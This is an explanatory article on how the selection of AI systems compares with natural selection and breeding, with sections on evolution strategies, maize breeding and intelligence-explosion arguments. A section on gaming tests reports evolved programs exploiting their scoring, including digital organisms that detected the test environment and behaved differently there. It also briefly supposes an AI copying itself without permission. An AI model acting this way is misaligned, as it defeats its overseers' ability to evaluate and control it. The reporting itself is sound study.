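# Human-directed selection of AI systems, natural selection and rapid capability gains

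## What selection means for organisms and for AI systems

Selection occurs when some variants in a population leave more copies or descendants than others, so their traits become more common. In natural selection, this happens without anyone choosing, because heritable variants differ in survival and reproduction. In human-directed selection, people set the criterion and decide which variants to keep, as breeders do with cattle or wheat. The development of artificial intelligence (AI) resembles breeding in some ways, since engineers produce variants of a system, score them, and build on those that score well.

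Forecasters often reason about AI from evolution because, before AI, it was the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Some use it to predict sudden gains in ability, and others to predict machines with an instinct for survival. These inferences are only as strong as the resemblance between evolution and AI development. Checking that resemblance means asking, for each stage of AI development, what varies, what is passed on, and what determines which variants are kept.

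### Three conditions and no selector

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary.

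The three conditions in the list can hold no matter who or what does the selecting. They hold in a herd where cows differ in milk yield, daughters tend to yield about as much as their mothers, and the farmer breeds only from the best milkers, just as they hold for wild deer that differ in how fast they run from wolves. The list also leaves open where the variation comes from, how long an individual lives before its success counts, and whether the "individual" is an animal at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry calls this deliberately general use of the term "capacious" because it covers a whole cycle of Darwin's process rather than one cause within it.

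These conditions are also general enough to apply to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three: there are many AI systems, they differ in how well they succeed, and developers retain and copy features of the successful ones. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree but reply that the conditions are minimal, so a process can meet them and still be Darwinian only to a degree. The claim that AI systems undergo selection is therefore close to trivially true, and it adds little to a forecast unless someone specifies what is doing the selecting.

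### What varies, what passes on and what decides

A current language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the network reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Gradient descent computes how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

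Lewontin's conditions do not really apply at this level, because there is only one network, with no rivals, and each new state of its parameters is calculated by correcting the previous one. People do set the criterion, by choosing the loss function and the training text.

The comparison with natural selection fits much better one level up, where researchers try different architectures (the layout of the network), training procedures and mixtures of data, often on small models first, and keep what works. The variants are designs, which researchers choose between by looking at scores, and code, data and know-how are passed on. In his 2026 essay *The Resource Frame*, Eric Drexler lists these same objects of selection and points out that none of them is selected for making an individual system persist. He adds that designs can inherit from their contemporaries as well as their predecessors.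 Any team can adopt another team's published idea and combine it with its own, whereas bats could not inherit the wing that birds evolved.

Post-training follows pre-training and turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic test or another model scores them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. This somewhat resembles selection, since attempts vary at random and the successful ones shape later behaviour. But the attempts all come from a single model, and training carries their effects forward by changing that model's parameters, again using a gradient.

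Many things people want from a model can't be tested automatically, so developers use human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then use its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore evaluates answers in place of a person, and it has flaws of its own.

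A developer may test several candidate models, or several saved states of one model, then release one and drop the rest. The released model's parameters can be copied exactly onto as many machines as the developer can pay for. The next model may start from those parameters or inherit only the training recipe. Customers then choose among released models, and the revenue determines which developers can afford another round of development. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy the more capable ones, which is a form of heredity across firms. The market is the only level of selection at which no single person sets the criterion, although people still choose what to buy. Drexler compares this process to the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for usefulness even though this makes them somewhat less fit for life in the wild.

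Selection also happens at very different speeds at different levels. Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not absolute time, and imagines AI generations passing within minutes. A gradient update does take seconds or less. But a generation here means producing variants, scoring them and building on those kept, so it takes at least as long as the scoring. If a quality shows only after three months of use, selection for it can go through at most four generations a year, however fast the computers are.

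### Why gradient descent is not trial and error

Gradient descent does not work by making random changes and keeping the good ones, though popular accounts often describe training as this kind of evolution. The size of the error is easy to calculate on a simple surface.

Suppose a model's error is half the squared distance between its parameters and their best setting. With two parameters, the error forms a round bowl. The gradient points directly away from the bottom, so a step in the opposite direction can halve the distance to it. Four such steps leave a sixteenth of the original distance. This is true for two parameters or seven billion, because a single calculation gives the slope in every direction. In a neural network, that calculation (backpropagation) takes roughly three times as much computation as running the network, so four steps take about as much as twelve runs.

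Mutation and selection can reduce the same error without a gradient. Each trial adds a small random change to every parameter and keeps it only if the error falls. When the number of parameters, d, is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the useful one. A mutation of length m moves only about m/√d towards or away from the bottom of the bowl, while its sideways movement up the wall adds about m²/2 to the error. At a distance r from the bottom, a mutation can therefore help only if it is small, with m around r/√d, and it then moves about r/d closer. With the best mutation size, about 27% of mutations succeed, and each trial shrinks the distance by an average fraction of 0.2/d. Getting ten times closer takes about 11d trials.

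Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth*, proved a limit for this kind of one-parent, one-offspring search on a broad class of bowl-shaped surfaces. In the long run, and for a large enough number of parameters d, the distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of at best exp(−1/d) per evaluation. Getting ten times closer therefore takes at least 2.3d evaluations. With a thousand parameters, gradient descent takes four steps, while this search takes at least 2,300 evaluations and more realistically 11,000. With seven billion parameters, gradient descent still takes four steps, while the search takes at least 16 billion evaluations. Real error surfaces are not round, and a long, narrow valley slows gradient descent too, in proportion to the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature. But the rate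 that Morinaga and colleagues could guarantee for mutation and selection worsens with both that ratio and d.

A middle course is to use random changes to estimate the gradient instead of searching for the best change. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that, given pairs of function evaluations, such methods converge more slowly than true gradient methods by a factor of at most √d, where d is the number of parameters. Because the error in this setting falls with the square root of the number of steps, they can need up to d times as many steps to match the gradient method.

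Drexler describes the underlying difference as one of information. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing further to its lineage, but even a poor intermediate state of a network provides a gradient, which gives a direction for improvement.

### Evolution strategies on language models

On those numbers nobody should be able to tune a large language model by random mutation. In 2025 a group at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT did it anyway. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, took models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary training, and fine-tuned all the parameters with an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1960s. Each round has four steps:

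1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter of each copy. Here N was 30; earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions and record its score.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores, meaning the distance from the average in standard deviations.
4. Move the parent by the average of the 30 noise patterns, each weighted by its z-score, and throw the copies away.

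The parent's parameters θ become θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise given to copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's z-score, α is the step size and N is the number of copies. If three copies scored 40, 50 and 60, their z-scores, which serve as the weights, would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update would then add a multiple of the best copy's noise to the parent's parameters and subtract the same multiple of the worst copy's noise.

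The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO set-ups and 17.9 for PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method. For one model with 3 billion parameters, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5%.

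The evolution strategy's advantage over reinforcement learning has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison on two small models and four tasks. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scored higher in seven of the eight pairings, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO rose from at most 14.5% in the first to 37.6% in the second. That suggests the original study used a weak baseline, and Abdi and colleagues list GRPO implementations and settings among the possible causes. They also found that as training on Countdown went on, a model tuned by evolution strategy lost about 10% of its best accuracy on an older common-sense test, while the GRPO model stayed level.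 The evolution strategy model's parameters had drifted about a thousand times further from their starting values than the GRPO model's.

Still, 30 random variants per round can improve a model with billions of parameters. The best evidence on whether they do so by selection comes from the same laboratory. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tracked how many offspring performed better than their parent. Early in training, a fair number did. The share then fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving, even over successive generations in which every offspring was worse than it was.

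Their explanation rests on the geometry of the bowl. In billions of dimensions, all random changes have nearly the same length, so all the offspring incur nearly the same penalty for the sideways movement. The remaining differences between them reflect the slope, so comparing bad offspring with worse ones still shows which direction is uphill. Averaging over more offspring then shrinks the useless part of the step. In the simplest version of their model, with d parameters and N offspring, the useful part has expected size α whatever the population, while the useless part is α√((d−1)/N). For 7 billion parameters and 30 offspring, the useless part is about 15,000 times the useful part, apparently without serious harm to the AI model.

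Dailey and colleagues then tested selection directly. They identified the best of the 30 offspring, scaled its change down to the size of a normal update, and applied only that change to the parent. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. They also tried mutations small enough that some offspring were better than the parent, but progress was even slower because jaggedness in the scores obscured the signal.

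Researchers disagree about how general these findings are. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution strategies must be ineffective and unstable because random directions in such a space barely overlap with the useful one. It recommends first narrowing the search to a few promising directions. The geometric claim is correct, as the 15,000-to-1 ratio illustrates, but the conclusion follows only if the useless movement does harm. On the tasks that Dailey and colleagues studied, it mostly did not, though it may partly explain the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues measured. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) made progress with only two pairs of mutations per round on sufficiently capable models. With so few pairs, z-scores turn tiny and huge differences into steps of the same size, and leaving out that conversion stopped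 the collapse.

So few variants probably suffice because the search starts from an already trained model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) points to findings that a small number of directions around such a model account for most of the improvement, so the effective d is far below the number of parameters. Training from scratch is a harder test. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training a small language model this way with populations of up to 1,048,576. The largest run slightly beat a conventional network trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, lower being better), but it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues also proved that the update converges on the gradient as the number of parameters grows,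 provided the mutations shrink fast enough.

Random variation plus a score can do work that engineers had left to gradients, at least on a model already trained with gradients. This narrows the contrast between organisms and AI systems, but only in that respect. The method is closer to estimating a slope than to survival of the fittest, because no offspring survives and the worst variants contribute as much as the best. It also works better the less it resembles a contest with a winner.

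### Criterion, evaluator and horizon

Setting aside how variants arise, human-directed selection of AI differs from natural selection in three respects.

| | Natural selection | Human-directed selection of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness criterion | Surviving offspring; nobody set it | A loss, score, preference or sale; people chose it |
| Evaluator | None; the organism lives or dies in its environment | A person, a reward model or an automatic test |
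| Evaluation horizon | A lifetime, and the lives of descendants | One token in pre-training, one answer or task in post-training, weeks of testing before release |

The evaluator, the criterion and the time horizon of selection can vary separately. An automatic test with no person in the loop still applies a criterion that people wrote. A market lengthens the horizon to months or years, but people still do the evaluating. A system that copied itself across computers without permission would have no evaluator, whatever criterion its makers had trained it on.

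### Three kinds of rapid progress

"Rapid capability gains" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Suppose AI systems have been gaining 5 points a year on a test.

Progress is fast if the rate is high by some stated comparison, even if it stays constant, for example at 20 points every year. It is accelerating if the rate rises, for example with yearly gains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 points. It is discontinuous if one new system departs from the earlier trend in a single step. An example is a jump of 50 points when the old pace was 5 a year, which is ten years of progress at once. Gains may well return to 5 a year afterwards.

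Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the longest task a system can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and eight, progress measured in hours is accelerating, but the growth rate is constant and a logarithmic chart shows a straight line. In a stricter sense, progress accelerates only if the doubling time itself shrinks. If the doubling time halved with each doubling, from six months to three and then to one and a half, any number of doublings would fit inside one year, which no physical process could keep up for long.

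One proposed cause of acceleration is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones do the next round of improving. The word "self" is slightly misleading, since the process can speed up without any lasting entity modifying itself. Drexler describes such a process, in which AI tools help to design architectures, generate training data and evaluate other systems. People may approve every change or none of them.

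The loop also does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose each round makes the research 10% faster. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, rounds get shorter and progress speeds up. If it takes 10% more work, the pace stays the same, and if it takes 20% more, each round takes longer than the one before.

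## 1859 to 2001: breeding, evolved programs and people as judges

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin also started from breeders. He first discussed domestic pigeons, sheep and garden plants, which people had visibly changed, and then argued that similar changes could happen without a breeder. He described two ways in which people select. In methodical selection, the breeder has a definite aim. Sir John Sebright, a pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In unconscious selection, owners breed from their best animals without planning to alter the breed, but alter it anyway. Two English farmers, Buckley and Burgess, kept sheep of the same pure stock for over fifty years, and the flocks came to look like different varieties, though neither man had intended it.

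Darwin used "natural selection" to mean the preservation of favourable variations and the rejection of injurious ones, without anyone trying to own or improve anything. Training an AI system towards a fixed score resembles methodical selection. Customers who each pick the most useful chatbot are closer to Buckley and Burgess, since none of them intends the direction in which the products change.

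Darwin thought that breeding was a much weaker method than natural selection. Breeders had little time and could act only on "external and visible characters", whereas in the wild a slight difference in any internal organ might decide whether an animal lived. They also shielded their animals from the harmful effects of the traits they selected. According to one account that Darwin repeated, more chicks of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons died in the egg than hatched, so fanciers helped them out of the shell. Fanciers selected for the short beak even though it would have wiped out the breed without their help.

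### What one round of selection gains

Geneticists later quantified the effect of selective breeding with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, which Hill (2010) sets out with its assumptions in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the trait's average in the chosen parents and its average in their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes, the part that offspring reliably inherit. The response, R, is how far the average shifts in the next generation. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation gives the selection intensity, which can be compared across traits.

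Suppose a trait follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its heritability is 0.5. A breeder tests equal numbers of males and females and breeds only from the best of each.

| Candidates of each sex | Selection intensity | Expected score of the best | Expected average of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.4 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82.4 | 66.2 |

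Testing a hundred times as many candidates in one round only about doubles the gain, but repeating the selection increases it far more. One round with 100 candidates raises the average by 12.5 points, while ten rounds with 10 candidates each could raise it by 77, provided each generation varies as much as the last.

That is a strong proviso. Breeding from a single pair uses up variation quickly, and Hill points out that the equation strictly covers only the first generation, because selection changes gene frequencies and therefore the variation that remains. To predict further ahead, breeders assume infinitely many genes, each with an infinitely small effect. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic, but it has worked well for dairy cattle.

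When an engineer copies the best of 1,000 AI models, the copy is exact, so nothing is lost in inheritance. But test scores include luck, so the share of their variance that reflects real ability takes the place of h². If luck accounts for half the variance, the top-scoring model scores about 82 on the first test and about 66 on the next.

### A century of maize

The longest record of this arithmetic in practice comes from the University of Illinois, where C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels in 1896. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that the researchers chemically analysed individual ears each year and, for most of the experiment, kept about one in five for seed. They bred four lines, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Chemical analysis had thus already removed part of Darwin's restriction, because it let breeders select for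 kernel contents they could not see.

Over 100 generations, the oil content of the high-oil line rose from 47 to 224 grams per kilogram. By generation 61, the selected lines were outside the range of any unselected maize, so the breeders had produced plants more extreme than any they started with. The low-oil line stopped responding to selection when its oil content was close to zero.

Progress in the high line was steady. It gained 2.2 grams per kilogram per generation over the first nine generations and 1.6 from generation 59 to generation 100. Over roughly the same span, its realised heritability, the response divided by the selection differential (how far the selected ears exceeded the line's average), fell from 0.50 to 0.08. For these figures to be consistent, the selection differential must have grown from about 4 grams per kilogram to about 20, and the ears did become more variable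 as their average rose. The breeders therefore kept making gains even though a smaller share of the selected ears' advantage passed to the next generation.

Most forecasts of the lines' progress failed. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) checked predictions against the first 61 generations. Extending the trend line gave seriously wrong predictions in at least 9 of 12 cases, and a formula for the response to selection did little better. Leng did predict the high-oil line very accurately by analysing the physical features of the kernel that make up its oil content. After a century of selection, Dudley concluded that progress had gone far beyond what the genetic variation in the original maize would ordinarily suggest.

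The most likely reason is that a large number of genes affect oil content. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contribute to the difference between the high and low lines, and that none accounts for more than 2% of it. Dudley estimates that the favourable variants were rare in the original maize, at a frequency of around 0.2, so selection could make them much more common. He also thinks interactions between genes were important, because a variant that once had no effect can gain one as other genes change. New mutations probably contributed too, as did growing conditions, at least for protein. After the researchers added nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's gain per generation rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams.

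Selection can also raise the oil content of maize faster than it did in Illinois. The Illinois high-oil line had 15.36% oil in its 50th generation, according to the Maize News Letter's *Illinois chemical strains*. Breeders in Beijing, who started from a different population, went from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 rounds of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*.

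Farm animals have changed about as much. Hill cites a trial that raised meat chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2001 strain on the same modern feed. At eight weeks the 1957 strain weighed 0.81 kg and the 2001 strain 3.95 kg, a doubling about every 19 years. Selecting for a few traits also weakened the birds' legs, lowered their survival and reduced the starch in the high-oil maize. Poultry breeders then added legs and survival to their criteria, and both improved. They could repair the damage because it showed up in traits they could measure.

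### Breeding compared with the fossil record

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared breeding with evolution in the wild by measuring change in standard deviations per generation. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) begins with experiments by the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who bred six lines of mice for large size, six for small size and six at random, for 23 generations. On average, the large lines gained 0.11 standard deviations per generation, the small lines lost 0.14 and the random lines barely changed.

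Fossil lineages appear to change far more slowly, at rates from about 0.01 down to 0.000001 over intervals of a hundred to a million generations. But a lineage that keeps reversing direction shows little net change however quickly it evolves, so Gingerich did not conclude that breeding is faster. He plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of the interval. Steady change in one direction gives a slope of 0, a random walk gives −0.5, and fluctuation around a fixed point gives −1. The fossils gave −1.02. He extended the lines back to a single generation and estimated that wild populations change by at least 0.2 standard deviations per generation, as fast as Falconer's mice or faster.

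De Lisle and Svensson (2025) restate an old objection to this method in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*. A rate is a change divided by a time, so a plot of rates against time has time on both axes. Suppose any two samples from a lineage differ by 0.2 standard deviations, whatever the gap between them. The rate is then 0.02 over 10 generations and 0.00002 over 10,000, which gives a slope of exactly −1. In six published datasets, they found that differences in the time interval alone explained over 99% of the variation in the relationship between rate and time. They recommend plotting the amount of change instead.

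This weakens Gingerich's extrapolation. If change does not accumulate over time, the line's value at one generation is the typical difference between samples, including any measurement error, which need not be how far a population moves in a generation. Fossils do seem to show this lack of accumulation over a long middle range of timescales. *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) describes changes over a hundred years as about as large as those over a hundred thousand.

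In *Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that evolutionary change fast enough for people to watch is too fast to matter in the long run. He was referring to bacteria in laboratory flasks.

The objection does not undermine Falconer's experiments, because he measured them every generation. The slopes for his selected lines were −0.24 and −0.15, close to steady change, compared with −0.84 for the lines he bred at random. In these data, breeding's clearest advantage is therefore that it keeps changing a trait in the same direction. A change of 0.11 standard deviations per generation adds up to 2.5 when a breeder keeps the same criterion for 23 generations, while a wild population may change as much in one generation and change back in the next.

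### How many bits selection can add

Standard deviations measure how far a trait has moved, but not how much design has accumulated in the genome. Robert Worden (1995), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, derived an upper bound on how fast the genetic information expressed in an organism's form and behaviour can grow. The bound is a few bits per generation for the whole organism and a small fraction of a bit for any one part, such as the brain, depending on how strongly selection acts on that part. Worden inferred that at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design separate the human brain from the chimpanzee's.

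The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). His model genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation, the fitter half of the offspring survive. If offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains at most about one good bit per generation. This matches a simple count in which choosing one of two candidates provides one bit of information, and choosing one of k provides log₂ k bits. If offspring also mix the genes of two parents, the gain rises to the order of √G, or thousands of bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits.

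The information comes from selection, not from mixing. The choice of which half of 2N offspring survive can carry nearly 2N bits in total. Without recombination, those bits are spread across competing lineages, and most are lost when their lineages die out. Recombination lets one descendant inherit improvements that arose in many lineages.

MacKay's result assumes a large population, recombination that shuffles genes freely, and gene effects that add up. If a gene's value depends on other genes, mixing two good genomes can produce a bad one. Still, when information is measured by the number of good genes, as MacKay does, selection is not generally limited to a few bits per generation. AI developers can combine ideas from any number of published designs, so they are closer to the case with recombination. Neither calculation limits gradient descent, which gets far more information from each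 example than a keep-or-discard decision provides.

### Turing's experimenter and the genetic algorithm

Alan Turing proposed applying selection to machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would try others and see which learned best. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

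Turing hoped that this would be quicker than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter could judge sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for lucky mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit Turing with the first proposal to produce control systems by Darwinian selection, although he was proposing a form of breeding, since an experimenter would do the judging.

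Computer scientists soon took up the random half of the idea. In a genetic algorithm, each candidate solution has a "genome", a string of symbols that might encode the connection strengths of a small neural network. The program scores every candidate with a formula called the fitness function, recombines pairs of the best genomes, adds random mutations and repeats the process. People write the formula, but a computer applies it, so human fatigue doesn't limit the scoring.

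Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which 80 small wheeled robots had to drive around a maze. In under 100 generations, most of them could do it without hitting the walls. The robots were round and could drive either way, but the best ones drove with their better-equipped side in front, since robots that went the other way tended to run into corners. They also drove at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots crashed. The fitness function set a goal without specifying either behavior, and both evolved because they suited the maze and the robots' hardware.

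In another experiment the researchers evolved predator robots and prey robots against each other, so each side faced an opponent that was also improving. Both sides went through a series of strategies, none of them stable. At one stage the predators caught their prey so reliably that they no longer had time to hit walls, and they lost the ability to avoid them. Abilities that stop affecting the score can disappear, as unused organs do in cave animals.

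Choosing only the top scorers removes diversity from a population and can leave it stuck on a mediocre solution, as Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*. In their simulations of microbe breeding, methods that kept specialists in different tasks generally beat the usual practice of keeping only the top scorer or the top tenth.

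Lalejini and colleagues also describe how researchers can direct evolution without screening each microbe, by arranging the environment so that the trait they want helps microbes survive. For example, a device called a morbidostat monitors the growth of bacteria and adjusts the dose of antibiotic to keep up the pressure for resistance. This process falls between breeding and natural selection, because people choose the trait but don't pick which microbes reproduce. It can handle far more variants than screening can, but it works only where researchers know how to tie the trait to survival.

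### Programs bred by eye

When no formula can score a quality, the programmer can have a person judge it instead. Richard Dawkins did this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numerical genes. The screen showed a parent's mutant offspring, and the user picked one to be the next parent. Within a few dozen generations, Dawkins had bred figures that looked like insects, though he had not planned to.

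In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), Karl Sims described a program that mutated and crossed the mathematical formulas that generate pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked without needing to understand the formulas. Floreano and Keller describe his later simulated creatures, whose fitness depended on the result of a contest instead of a user's taste. Two creatures fought for control of a cube. Some evolved arms to hold the cube, and others dropped a heavy body segment on it.

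People judge candidates slowly and get tired. Hideyuki Takagi's survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) identified human fatigue as the field's greatest problem. Users could compare only as many candidates as they could take in at once, and most searches had to stop after 10 or 20 generations. A user who picks one picture out of 16 for 20 generations looks at 320 pictures, whereas the maze experiment needed 8,000 evaluations for 100 generations of 80 robots. Counted the same way as before, the user's choices provide at most 4 bits of information each, or 80 bits in total, which is equivalent to ten characters of plain text.

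Physical machines are also slow to judge because they have to be built. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes a study of swimming robots, with tails the researchers made by hand, that ran for 10 generations of three robots each. By comparison, a study of cooperation among foraging robots ran for 300 generations with a population of 1,000.

One remedy for user fatigue in Takagi's survey was to train a model on the user's past ratings and let it predict the rest. This is the idea behind the reward model. Fatigue no longer limits the number of ratings, but they come from a model that has only learned to imitate the user.

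### Meeting the criterion and missing the purpose

Automatic evaluators avoid the fatigue of human judges, but they apply the scoring rule exactly as programmers wrote it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects accounts of the results from dozens of researchers. In one, Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk or crawl, and scored them on their average speed over a short trial. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and the trial ended before their inability to get up could lower their average.

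A program that evolved repairs for faulty software was used to fix a routine that sorted lists. The test checked whether the items in the output were in order. The evolved repair returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that marked the test environment. When Ofria made the test inputs match those of the main environment, organisms evolved that used their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random, so some still passed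 the test.

None of these programs needed to understand the test. Random variation produced a few candidates that passed it, and selection multiplied them. A longer trial could have ruled out the falling creatures, and a check that every item was still there could have ruled out the empty list. Ofria's organisms are more troubling because the test selected against faster copying while the main environment still favored it, so any mutation that let fast copiers pass the test had an advantage. These anecdotes cannot show how often programs exploit tests this way, since researchers remember and submit the striking cases, but they do establish that blind search can find gaps in a test.

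### Who would control artificial evolution

Ofria remained in charge of his organisms and could change the test or switch off the computer. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin did not expect such control to last. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), they predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design artificial organisms that reproduced and evolved into new forms. They expected these organisms to gain at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction, after which evolutionary change would become extremely rapid.

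The speed would come from a different kind of inheritance. Animals cannot genetically pass on what they learn, but an artificial organism could work out an improvement and build it directly into its offspring. Farmer and Belin called this a Lamarckian component, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired. This is Turing's second reason for expecting a quick result, except that the organism works out the improvement instead of the experimenter. Farmer and Belin did not estimate how much each generation would gain. Their forecast also depends on the organisms being able to tell real improvements from apparent ones, which Ofria had found difficult even with full control of the test.

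## 1965 to 2013: human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion

Farmer and Belin were not the first to expect machines to speed up progress by designing their own successors. The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, made the case a generation earlier. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in four steps:

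1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, which would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had written that the important thing would be to give these machines the aim of serving human beings.

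People would still have to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good expected it to contain a large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child learns from a teacher, while engineers found the right settings by successive approximation. Human-directed selection would lead up to the intelligence explosion, when machines would take over the design work.

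The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth also requires an assumption about the size of the improvements. Each machine might build a better one while the improvements shrank so fast that the total gain stayed small. Good offered only a guess about the size of the gains, which was that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

### Returns on each round of improvement

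The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky focused mainly on that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

When k is below 1, AI research fizzles out. Suppose, for example, that the improvement an AI system can make is the natural logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work then bring 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 13.8 units brings only about 0.00001 more. When k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially, but people have some time to react. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion requires k well above 1 and short rounds of reinvestment.

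The length of a round matters as much as k. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, or 1,200 times as fast. In AI development, a round cannot be shorter than the time it takes to evaluate the new system.

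### Reading returns from the hominid record

Nobody could measure k for AI systems that did not yet exist, so Yudkowsky used the evolution of human ancestors as evidence. Natural selection had improved their brains for millions of years. If the returns had fallen sharply, each gain in intelligence should have taken far more selection than the one before.

Yudkowsky found no sign of this in the fossils. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so brains also did not have to become a hundred times larger. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms.

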